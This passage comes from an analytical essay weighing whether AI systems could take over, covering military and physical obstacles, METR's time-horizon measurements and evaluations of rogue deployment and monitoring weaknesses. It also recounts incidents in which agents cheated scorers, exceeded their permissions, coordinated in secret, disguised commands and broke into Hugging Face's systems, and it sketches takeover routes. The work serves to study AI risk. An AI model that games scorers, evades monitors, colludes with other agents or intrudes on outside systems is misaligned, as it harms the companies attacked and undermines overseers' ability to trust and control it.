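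Steckler gives the most detail on taking weapons. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its aircraft, ships, tanks and small arms are mostly under physical guard, need people to operate them, and have no internet connection. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and guns. He says a swarm of agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The "AI-enabled" drones now in service mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

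The military would have to replace much of an arsenal like this before AI could take it over, and Steckler doubts it would do so quickly. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019.

To build weapons, an AI would have to set up automated factories, capture existing ones, or persuade people to make the weapons. Steckler expects physical bottlenecks to take a long time to resolve, and the world to grow more alert to the risks of AI in the meantime. A weapons factory is also much harder to hide than a program, because it needs land, power and deliveries. It would have to produce a great deal before it could threaten a large army.

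Getting soldiers to stand down could involve threats, extortion, persuasion, or control of something that makes resistance look too risky, such as the nuclear arsenal. Leaders would have to issue the order, and their forces would have to comply. An officer who receives a strange order can call to check it, and some officers would refuse even a genuine one.

Steckler grants that AI might overcome any one of these obstacles. His case is that too many unlikely things must happen together.

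The objection that AI lacks physical control of equipment has merit, but it works better against some versions of a takeover than others. GovAI's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, a summary of Steckler's own research, notes that AI already has a growing role in intelligence analysis and in supporting commanders' decisions. The barriers are higher for physical machines such as autonomous drones. But commanders decide where to send helicopters based on orders and intelligence, so an AI system that shaped both could direct a good deal of equipment it couldn't operate itself. It would keep that control only until enough people noticed that its information was false.

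Competition could also speed up adoption. According to GovAI, the Pentagon has orders to become an "AI-first" force, and Scharre argues that war pushes militaries to take humans out of decisions even when they would rather not. The system that used floppy disks for decades was never used in combat, so it is weak evidence about how fast a military would change if it were losing.

Listing the obstacles to a takeover is a good way to find out what it would need, but it doesn't give a probability unless one also knows how the obstacles are related. Suppose, for illustration, that each route to a takeover needs five things to happen, and each has a 50% chance. If they are all independent, a single route has about a 3% chance of working, and the chance that at least one of three such routes works is about 9%. But they probably aren't independent. A system able to fool a company's security team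 is probably better than average at fooling officers, and a government careless about one safeguard is probably careless about others. If all five steps depended entirely on one underlying fact, such as whether AI had become a far better strategist than people, the route would have a 50% chance of working.

### Intelligence and physical bottlenecks

Steckler's doubts are about armies. Others object more broadly that believers in AI catastrophe treat intelligence as if it could substitute for matter.

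Their main target is the case Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argues that superintelligence and a motive are not enough to establish that humanity would be annihilated. Someone has to explain how they would lead to that outcome, and Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation. He thinks people who predict extinction know nothing about how war works. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, so his objection does not depend on machines falling short of it.

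The physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh also accepts that superintelligence is possible. But in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026) argues that confidently predicting a takeover in the physical world requires knowing how it would happen, unlike predicting that the better player will win at chess. Someone has to haul materials across the globe, and preparations for a worldwide attack can give it away. Kaveh applies this argument to *AI 2027*, where an AI system called Consensus-1 kills everyone in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

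Marcus and Kaveh are right that the argument has a gap. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's position, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. Under that definition, a superintelligence would win a war more or less automatically. But the definition covers two different things, being better at military planning and having a better army. A modern army would beat a cavalry regiment from 1825 because it has modern guns, but someone alone in a field in 1825 who only knew how to design those guns would lose to the same regiment.

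The best reply is that machines may not have to supply the physical means themselves. No dictator has ever controlled a country by his own strength. Dictators give orders, and enough other people carry them out from fear, for pay or because they believe in the cause. An AI system could hire people, deceive them, threaten them, or work through a human leader who thought he was in charge. Human dependence on AI would help it even more, because people would build the data centres, power plants and robots for their own reasons and connect AI to them. If people had already spent twenty years doing this work, Kaveh's haulage problem would be much smaller.

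This help could dry up quickly once people realised what they were helping, so the reply makes concealment even more important. It also suggests that an AI system would have good reason not to attack people early. *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, an interactive model, explores this with three quantities, each on a scale where 1 is full capacity. They are human industry (H), self-sufficient machine industry (M) and the working computers on which AI runs (C):

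- dH/dt = r_H·H·(1 − H) − D(M)·H
- dM/dt = r_M·C·S(H,M)·(1 − M) − δ_M·M
- dC/dt = r_C·(S(H,M) − C)

In the first equation, human industry regrows at a rate r_H while AI disrupts it at a rate D. In the second, machine industry grows when AI has both computers and industrial support (S), and wears out at a rate δ_M. The support can come from human or machine industry. In the third, computing capacity moves towards the level that S can sustain.

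If the disruption is steady, human industry in the first equation settles at 1 − D/r_H. Disruption at half the recovery rate cuts human industry in half, and disruption at or above the recovery rate destroys it. If machine industry can't yet take over, support then falls, the computers fail, and the AI system destroys itself along with its victims. A system that waits until machine industry is mature can avoid this. The model's numbers are invented, so it can't show how long the wait would be.

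Marcus and Kaveh's objection is strong against the prediction of near-total extinction by 2030, but weaker against the prediction of a takeover. Extinction would require machines to manage without people, while a takeover could happen much sooner because people could still be working in the mines, power stations and chip factories.

### Does a takeover need general intelligence?

Bundy's argument depends on the premise that only a machine with general intelligence could threaten humanity. People who fear superintelligence often accept something close to this premise. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, think the danger comes from systems with human-level generality, which they expect to quickly become superintelligent. So the two sides largely agree about what kind of machine would be dangerous, but disagree about whether it is coming soon.

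A takeover would draw on planning, deception, computer security, persuasion and organization, but it would not need the full range of human intellectual ability. Being unable to follow a film or teach a child to read would not make a system less dangerous. Poor long-term memory would not rule a system out either, if its agents could keep written records for one another. Machines that lacked a skill might be able to hire someone who had it.

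Morgan S (2026), in *Attack graphs for AI takeover*, points out that the ability a machine would need also depends on the physical powers it starts with. There is no fixed level of intelligence above which a takeover becomes possible. People can lower the ability needed by giving machines weapons, laboratories or authority, as the Star Wars plan would have done, and raise it by withholding them.

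The best defence of Bundy's premise is that a takeover is a contest. A company that uses AI for its accounts can avoid giving it tasks it does badly, but an enemy would look for those tasks. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that commercial AI succeeds partly because it works within stable institutions, which may be absent in war, and that the complexity and uncertainty of security competition tend to frustrate ambitious military automation. A machine that could be fooled by some odd trick might win for months and then lose everything when an enemy found the trick. Keeping control would also require a wider range of abilities than gaining it, because somebody would have to keep the economy running for the machines to stay in power.

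A machine might need something like general intelligence to take over if humanity were united and well informed, but it might need much less if people had already handed over most of their decisions and didn't know that anything was wrong. So Bundy can't deduce that no machine is a threat from the premise that no machine has general intelligence. The lack of general intelligence is still some evidence of safety, since many of the abilities that make a system general would also help it to take over.

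### Does a takeover need an intelligence explosion?

Hawking's warning joined two ideas, machines that redesign themselves ever faster and machines that end human rule. *AI 2027* and MIRI's arguments join them too. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI to spend little time near human level, and point out that in the game of Go it went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Yet an explosion and a takeover are different kinds of event. An explosion is a change in how capable AI is, and a takeover is a change in who is in control. All four combinations are possible:

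| | No intelligence explosion | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **No takeover** | AI improves steadily and people keep control, though accidents like the one Bundy feared could still happen | AI improves extremely fast but obeys its owners, who may become very powerful |
| **Takeover** | People come to depend on AI over decades, and AI systems of roughly human ability use that dependence to seize control | AI races past human ability and then seizes control, as in *AI 2027* |

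Of the possible combinations, people most often overlook a takeover without an intelligence explosion. Suppose human engineers improve AI at an ordinary pace for thirty years, and machines never much exceed a good human professional. The machines could still be cheap, very numerous and in charge of banks, power grids and military planning. If they shared a goal and could coordinate in secret, they could take over without any one of them being a genius. Cotra's route through an AI company relies on successive models getting better, but human researchers could make those improvements. A slow pace would give people longer to notice the danger, but also longer to become dependent on the machines.

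Cotra herself describes how there could be an explosion without a takeover. The leading AI companies are now within a few months of one another. If AI greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability, and the leading company might have systems that no government could defend itself against. The police and the army would then have to rely on that company. Machines that did exactly what the company's chief executive ordered would be enough for this to happen. People would still be in control, but power would be concentrated to a frightening degree. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

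A machine takeover and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but either could make the other more likely. An explosion would leave people less time to detect bad goals in machines and could make the machines far more capable than anyone trying to restrain them. After a takeover, nobody could slow down machines that were improving themselves.

Arguments that computing hardware will stop improving, or that self-improvement will bring diminishing returns, therefore concern how fast a threat could grow. They don't rule out a takeover by machines that improved slowly and that people trusted too much.

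## How competent present machines are at what a takeover needs

Researchers have more quantitative data on planning, or at least on something close to it, than on any other requirement for a deliberate takeover. They measure how large a task an AI agent can complete correctly.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

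1. METR pays skilled professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The average time of those who succeed is the task's length.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at a task of any length.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

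For example, an agent might succeed half the time at two-hour tasks, and its odds of success might halve each time the task length doubles.

| Time a human needs | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the agent would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of a little over a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. But the example shows why a long 50% horizon is a poor guide to work like concealment, where a single mistake can ruin the whole effort.

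A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably succeed at some and reliably fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

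In March 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the more recent pace was closer to four months. By January 2026 the record was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra guessed then that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March Claude Opus 4.6 had been measured at about 12 hours, and the guess already looked much too conservative, as Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

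That estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in METR's set of tasks, and METR had often guessed rather than measured how long people take on the few very long tasks that remained. METR (2026) had enlarged the set only in January. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

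### Why the measurements are getting harder

In November 2026 METR published a new round of tests on public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is the length of the tasks. Each time METR times an expert on a three-week task, it has to pay for three weeks of work.

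A takeover also needs judgment. METR's new tests include much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some other capabilities kept growing exponentially. Developers can train a model by trial and error on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Training a model this way to choose a research direction is much harder, because nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good.

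Even where METR can measure horizons, the numbers need careful interpretation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) recalculated them for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. He found that, for AI, tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take them thirty. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth on METR's chart thus required less improvement in ability than the chart suggests. The growth since 2025 has mostly been above half an hour, where METR's assumption works well.

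The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon measured at 12 hours could really be as short as 5 or as long as 28.

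A larger doubt is whether the chart reflects performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares it with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. Extending METR's measure to the best models of September 2026, using their scores on Epoch AI's index, gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work and 177 times Google's, which would put the companies' own figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. A fairer comparison, using the same models on both sides, gives gaps of 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

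Some of that gap is probably due to the requests rather than the models. People at work make requests that are vague, impossible, or dependent on a conversation the model never saw. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. But a takeover would be messy too, and the machines would have no clear specification for it.

Horizons also vary a lot between skills. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that when models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software and reasoning, their horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, but growing at a similar rate. METR's main task set doesn't cover persuading officers or running a power grid, so we can't assume that a 12-hour horizon in software applies to those tasks.

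### What agents could do inside AI companies

METR has also studied whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a rogue deployment. This is much closer to takeover, because a rogue deployment is the first step on Cotra's route through an AI company.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write out as they work. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts the evidence as a detective might:

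- **Means:** what harmful actions could agents take?
- **Motive:** would they attempt them?
- **Opportunity:** would the attempts succeed, given the companies' safeguards?

METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

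The motive was mostly mundane, since developers reward agents for completing tasks, often with a limit on computing power, which makes extra computing power worth having. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through a particular account, but the account had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scorer would check only the final output, searched online for a free AI model, and used that instead. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) gives this as the kind of case most relevant to rogue deployments. After METR made one programming task hard enough, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at that task.

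According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from wanting power, but it shows that an agent can break rules simply because they are in the way of its task.

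METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a rogue model, to test what opportunity such a model would have. Rein found weaknesses in the company's monitoring, which Anthropic began to fix. But doing anything meaningful takes many actions, and Rein estimated that a rogue model would be caught within days, or at most weeks. The most capable models also needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives monitors a chance to read their plans. METR thinks monitors able to read Rein's notes would have caught Rein almost immediately.

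The agents' weaknesses were largely in strategy and stealth:

- Rein wrote 16 plans for subverting Anthropic's monitoring that would work and 16 that wouldn't. The best internal Anthropic models did little better than chance at telling them apart.
- In tests of sabotage, agents gave justifications that didn't hold together and drew attention to themselves by checking whether the sabotage had worked.
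- Claude Opus 4.7 got $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in any of four runs.
- An AI in charge of a San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

By contrast, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were good at work where they could try something, see at once whether it had helped, and try again. An agent hiding from an investigator gets no such feedback, because the first clear sign of failure may be getting caught.

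The assessment was voluntary, which limited what it could reveal. Any company could have withdrawn silently partway through, and all of them could redact non-public information. METR admits it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. It stands by its conclusions, and it had more access than earlier outside evaluators.

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. An unplanned test happened first, in July.

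### The attack on Hugging Face

Over several days in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on the risks of misaligned AI. They published their account in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

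On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some of those stuck on impossible tasks found a way to exchange messages.

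About 1,200 agents used the resulting message board over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They assigned each other jobs and developed rules for sharing equipment, although the rules sometimes failed and conflict followed. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others.

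The agents wanted a passing score. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of what they did next was an attempt to fool or tamper with that check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked.

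On 10 July, an agent found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, the agents were running their own programs on the company's servers and moving through its systems. About 700 agents took part in total. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this phase quickly joined. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

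Besides the break-in, the agents obtained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own internal systems. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran. These were small trials, and the agents' reasoning behind them was always about the automated scorer, never about deceiving humans. The investigators saw no agent succeed in altering earlier records.

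As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the scorer never made the check that the agents expected, so they could have passed by handing in the flags they had on the first evening. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days on a difficult and criminal project to avoid that check. This fits METR's finding from the spring that agents are much better at carrying out a technical plan than at judging whether it makes sense.

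The attack died down without being defeated. By the morning of 12 July, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why so many ended at the same time. The remaining agents had found little at Hugging Face that would help them trick the scorer, and activity fell sharply.

Working in such numbers makes it easier for machines attempting a takeover to break into systems, but harder for them to stay hidden. If each of 700 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%, and that agent can share the method with the rest on a message board. If each also has an independent 1% chance of leaving a clue that exposes the group, the chance that none does is 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. Real agents are not independent, so the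 actual figures would differ, but both effects would remain.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 full records of agents' work, far more than they could read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". Their data missed a small part of the communication. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could redact non-public information, although they say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions without a note in the text. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The broad outline is probably reliable, since the message board itself survives, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

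### Anthropic's incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

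These incidents are less alarming than the Hugging Face attack, because the models had at least some reason to think that breaking in was allowed. But they make it harder to dismiss the July attack as peculiar to one company's models.

### Half way to a takeover, or a test gone wrong

The investigation shook Cotra, who had expected to find a few agents that had separately escaped and stolen some answers. She wrote that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

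Cotra was measuring a change in behaviour between the earlier cases, which typically involved a single agent that edited a test or looked up an answer, and those in July, when more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that outlasted many of them. Some of those projects aimed to cover the agents' tracks. Cotra thinks another jump of that size could lead agents to try hard to maintain a secret, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company. She expects the best agents will probably be able to establish one by about the end of February 2027. A takeover would come later, if the deployment survived and people kept handing work to it.

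A sceptic can accept all of these facts and find them much less frightening. The agents were trying to pass a test, not seize an AI company, and the whole campaign depended on runs that OpenAI had started and paid for. It also took place entirely inside computers, so Jake Steckler's attack helicopters would have been as safe on 13 July as on 7 July.

The sceptical reading describes what happened better. Cotra's figure doesn't measure how much of the work of taking over is already done, because most of the obstacles Steckler lists, such as armies and factories, weren't tested. A group can go a long way towards being willing to attempt something while still being far from able to do it.

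But the agents' modest goal shouldn't reassure the sceptic much. Hundreds of them attacked a real company for the sake of a test score, so machines can attack without first having a grand desire for power that developers might notice. If agents had a longer task that people were likely to interrupt, the same disposition could give them a reason to prevent the interruption.

The main disagreement between the two sides is about concealment. Cotra argues that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, and could easily have hidden their tracks better if they had been worried about human investigators instead of an automated scorer. That may be true, but in METR's tests in the spring, agents that did try to avoid notice made obvious mistakes and could barely tell good plans from bad ones, which suggests that "easily" is too strong. In July the agents showed that they can cooperate on a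 large scale, which is a new and worrying ability, but this didn't test whether they can hide from people who are looking for them.

### The requirements one by one

In the table, "shown" means that agents have done the thing in the real world, and "partly shown" means that they have done a weaker version of it or plausibly could.

| What a takeover needs | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that control would serve | Partly shown | Agents knowingly went beyond their task in pursuit of a score. METR knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios. |
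| Planning over weeks or years | Partly shown | Agents complete some software projects that take people weeks, and a group of them kept joint projects going for five days. Their strategic judgment is poor. |
| Concealment | Not shown | Agents could plausibly hide a small deployment from casual oversight, but not a large one from an active investigation. |
| Access to other people's systems | Shown | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and Claude models broke into outside systems in Anthropic's tests. |
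| Computing power and money | Partly shown | Agents could plausibly obtain modest computing power inside an AI company. Given $5,000 to invest, one made nothing. |
| Physical force, or people to supply it | Not shown | The Hugging Face attack was entirely digital. |
| Surviving the human response | Not shown | METR judged that agents lacked the means to make a rogue deployment highly robust, and the July attack faded once its coordinators' runs ended. |

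The verdict on concealment matters most for Cotra's route, because there the company itself would supply most of the other things a takeover needs. It is also the verdict most likely to be out of date, because the evidence comes from models that companies were using in February and March 2026, and they have since built much stronger ones.

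## Whether present incompetence is a reason not to worry

On the evidence of 2026, machines cannot yet take over. Bundy reached a similar judgment in 2017 and therefore did not believe that "now is the time to worry", but that conclusion needs a further premise.

1. Machines cannot take over now.
2. Either they will stay unable to, or people will get enough warning to stop them.
3. So nobody needs to act yet.

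A six-month-old baby can't open the medicine cupboard. Parents who haven't bought a lock know that the baby will learn to, but they can rely on having enough warning, because the baby will crawl and pull itself up on the furniture first, and a lock takes an afternoon to fit. With AI, people dispute both whether there will be warning signs and whether those signs will leave enough time to act.

### Past hype

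Bundy's argument relied mainly on the claim that machines would stay incompetent for the foreseeable future. One reason he gave was that earlier waves of excitement about AI had not produced general intelligence. Brooks similarly wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and 1980s, and he believed they were doing so again in 2017.

Two failed waves are weak evidence that the next one will fail. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a track record alone, gives the next attempt a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success after n failures, which is 1 in 4 after two. The rule is crude, since it ignores how hard the problem is and how much faster computers had become. But someone who knew only the history of hype should still have given the 2017 wave a fair chance of succeeding.

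Technologies that eventually work also often disappoint people first. Brooks quotes the futurist Roy Amara, who held that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The US military launched its first GPS satellites in 1978, and the programme was nearly cancelled several times, but electrical grids now use GPS to stay synchronized. Brooks expected AI to follow this pattern, but to take much longer than enthusiasts thought.

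The wave of 2017 led six years later to GPT-4, a broader system than Bundy's induction from past hype predicted. That track record was a poor guide to how broad machines would become, but his forecast about AGI itself has not clearly failed, because people still argue over whether any system counts as AGI.

### Common sense

Bundy's other main ground was that machines lacked commonsense reasoning. His source was a 2015 review by Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus. Davis was also helping to build a test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. Grammar doesn't show which is meant, so a program apparently has to know something about objects and containers.

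When researchers ran the Winograd Schema Challenge as a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance. By November 2019 the best program scored over 90%. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and colleagues accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that they had acquired common sense by doing so. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever tricks for one narrow kind of puzzle.

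Kocijan and colleagues are probably right about the programs of 2019, which engineers had tuned to puzzles of this kind. But the episode should make people careful about relying on machines' lack of common sense for safety. Experts had thought the test was far beyond the technology of its day, yet programs beat it in less than a decade. If nobody can name a task that machines will fail until they have common sense, we can't use their lack of it to predict which dangerous tasks they will fail.

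More recent tests give a mixed picture:

- *BrainBench* (2026) asked eight leading models 100 brainteasers that people find trivially easy. The best got 80.3% right.
- SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, put Claude Fable at 81.9% and people at 83.7%. Tabbit (2026), a software vendor, reports that Fable 5.1 has since reached 86.6%. The human figure comes from only nine participants, so the two are roughly level.
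- *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) set visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, managed 10.6%.

Machines now answer everyday text questions nearly as well as people, but in July 2026 they were still very far behind on some tasks that require looking carefully. That weakness is reassuring about out-of-control factory robots, but much less so about agents breaking into computers, because that work is mostly text.

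### The limits of Turing machines

The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) offered a more principled reason to expect machines to remain incompetent. In *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, he pointed out that every computer is a version of the Turing machine, the mathematical model that sets the limits of what computers can do. He wrote that such a machine has no understanding, consciousness or intuitions, and lacks "the intelligence even of a mouse". He compared existing smart technology to climbing a tree, which brings nobody closer to the moon.

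Turing machines have limits, such as being unable to work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But nobody has shown that people can do this either, or that seizing power would require it. Floridi's remarks about consciousness concern a machine's inner life, but a machine without one could still plan an attack. He accepted that machines could "outsmart us, outperform us and replace us" at a growing number of tasks.

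Floridi also made claims that others could check. He wrote that there had been no progress on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He said programs still used tricks from the 1960s, and one prizewinner had failed a puzzle about a car and a parking space. That puzzle is essentially a Winograd schema, a type that programs could solve within four years.

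*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports an experiment in which judges chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time. They picked GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

Floridi observed that machines succeed largely because people rebuild the world to suit them, as when they design a factory around its robots. He meant this to show that claims of machine intelligence are exaggerated. But if people keep rearranging the world for AI, machines will be able to do damage in it with less ability.

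### Minds as systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest claim, which is that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue as follows:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in open-ended dialogue.
2. A computer program can only implement a mathematical model.
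3. A machine without human dialogue ability would not have general intelligence.
4. So there can be no AGI.

The University at Buffalo announced Landgrebe and Smith's 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, with the words ["not by 2025, not ever"]. The second edition (2025) kept the core argument, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restated it in October in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

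The technical part concerns ergodic processes, in which the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a non-ergodic example in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over all gamblers, wealth grows 5% a round, so a $100 stake becomes about $13,000 after 100 rounds, but that average comes from a few extraordinarily lucky people. A typical gambler wins half the rounds and loses half. Each pair of a win and a loss multiplies the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which leaves about 52 cents after 100 rounds.

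A machine learning model's error on its training data is a good estimate of its future error only if the future data come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never settles into a fixed distribution, so good results in training can't guarantee good results later.

Landgrebe and Smith are right about the guarantee, but a system without one may still work, and people have no guarantee either. They say that the human brain copes with unprecedented situations, and as strict materialists they accept that it is a physical system. They argue that nobody could obtain a model of it, since that would mean specifying the state of some 10²⁶ particles. But a machine may not need to copy a brain to do what brains do. Developers built language models without any theory of dialogue, by training them until they predicted text well.

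Landgrebe and Smith's argument also covers trained models, so we can fairly test the argument by its predictions. In 2019 they expected most people to quickly sense that something was wrong with a machine's conversation. Jones and Bergen's results contradicted this for short written chats in English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) then found the same in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. In its 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

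Their prediction has been more accurate for speech, which was their main concern. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English speakers to be human 86.7% of the time, but the best machine only 37.8%. Several of the systems tested used older models, such as GPT-4o. A few minutes of chat is also much easier than the full range of human dialogue, so these tests refute the prediction that machines would be found out quickly, but not the claim of impossibility.

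Landgrebe and Smith now put more weight on faulty benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's decision to stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which would have understated the model's ability. OpenAI also found that models could reproduce some solutions from memory, which would have inflated their scores. Landgrebe and Smith admit that bad benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

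Even a proof that AGI is impossible would not settle the matter, because a takeover might not need the full range of human abilities.

### Mars and the asteroid

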